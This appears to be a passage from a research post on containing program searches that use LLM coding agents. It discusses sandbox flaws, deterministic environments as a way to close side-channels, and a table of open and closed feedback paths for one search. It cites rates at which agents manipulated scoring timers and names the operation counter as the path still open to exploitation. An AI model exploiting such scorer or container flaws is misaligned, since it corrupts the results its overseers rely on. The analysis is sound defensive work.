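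Finally, the protections can have flaws. A candidate may trigger a bug in the virtual machine or container (an isolated environment for running software) that confines it. If the bug improves the candidate's score, it creates a new feedback path, and the search will favour candidates that trigger it. Adding a second barrier helps most when the two fail independently. In that case, two barriers that each miss one exploit in 1,000 would together miss only one in a million, but two containers on the same operating system share that system's flaws.

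### Closing inward channels

*Side-channels*, by a researcher who posts as davidad, proposed closing inward channels by running a deterministic program without clocks, networks or sources of randomness. For a program search, this supports a stronger conclusion than the post draws. Suppose candidates run in such an environment, a metered virtual machine calculates their resource use, and the scorer is also deterministic. The score is then a fixed function of the candidate's code and the test inputs. Heating the chip, sending a radio signal or slowing down another program can't change it, provided the machine computes everything correctly. Such outward effects still occur and could still do harm.

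davidad adds a condition about the inputs, which should reveal nothing about the outside world that the program isn't supposed to know. A program that learns Go by playing against itself meets this condition. So does a search for sorting routines, but a search that tests its candidates on a company's server logs does not.

Rounding was one reason commenters doubted that real processors could meet the requirement of correct computation. One commenter called the argument somewhat circular, saying that nothing can leak in without nondeterminism, but that the hard part is removing all of it from processors with unknown flaws. The commenter also pointed out that practical AI systems do many calculations in parallel, so the order in which they finish can vary.

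In reply, davidad pointed out that blockchains already run programs deterministically, because all their computers must agree on the results. Making graphics processors deterministic would take more work, but davidad expects no noticeable loss of speed compared with current good practice. The post also concedes that error correction never makes hardware perfect.

These doubts are more serious for some searches than for others. Small programs that run one instruction at a time avoid parallel calculation, and software can keep the rounding rules constant. The method doesn't help in a kernel search, where the score has to depend on the speed of a real chip. An engineer can also score the same candidates on two different types of machine. If the scores differ, something about the hardware has affected them, but matching scores don't rule out a flaw that both machines share.

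### A judgement of one search

In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, for example, the scoring for the operation-count search removes most of the obvious feedback paths. A coding agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 48 programs, and the scorer tested each one on 20 types of particle collision.

| Path | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Closed | The score counts operations, and the agent receives no timings |
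| The scorer's code and the stored programs | Closed unless the container fails | The agent can change only its program and a scratch folder |
| Leaked answers | Closed unless the container fails | Each evaluation uses new, secret test inputs |
| Wrong results | Nearly closed | The scorer checks four new inputs for each type of collision |
| The operation counter | Open to unknown flaws | An operation that the counter missed would improve the score |
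| Files from earlier sessions | Closed only if each session starts with an empty scratch folder | Later sessions could otherwise use them |
| The researchers' choices | Open | They extended the search from 20 planned rounds to 50 |

The counter is the path most worth checking, because a flaw in it would affect the score directly. There is fairly good evidence that the winning program did not exploit such a flaw. It ran 5.9 times as fast as the original, which would be unlikely if it had only avoided being counted. Its operation count was also exactly the same on 400 new evaluations, 20 for each type of collision.

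The remaining N·p is much less certain. A language model wrote the programs, so the blind base rate of one in a billion, which would give about 0.00000005 exploits in 48 submissions, doesn't apply. If the model produced exploits as often as gpt-5-mini apparently did on transaction scheduling, about once in 8,000 proposals, the expected number would be 0.006. At the 14.5% rate that Lin and colleagues found, it would be about seven. Seven is probably too high, because their agents had a reason to manipulate the timer and this search removes that reason.

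Submissions are also only part of N, since the agent tests and repairs each program before submitting it. If each of the 48 sessions included 20 test runs, there would be 960 runs that never reached the outside scorer. The expected number of exploits among them is 0.12 at a rate of one in 8,000 runs, and about 139 at a rate of 14.5%. The risk from these runs depends mostly on which files and networks the agent can reach from its workspace, and little on the paths back to the score.

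This search seems safe to run in a container with no open network access and only disposable files, as long as someone reads the winning program before adding it to physics software. The model may need a connection to its provider, but the programs being tested do not. To get stronger evidence about the counter, an engineer could plant a harmless flaw in it and compare searches with and without the flaw. One search cost the equivalent of about $49 in model use, so 20 searches of each kind would cost roughly $2,000.
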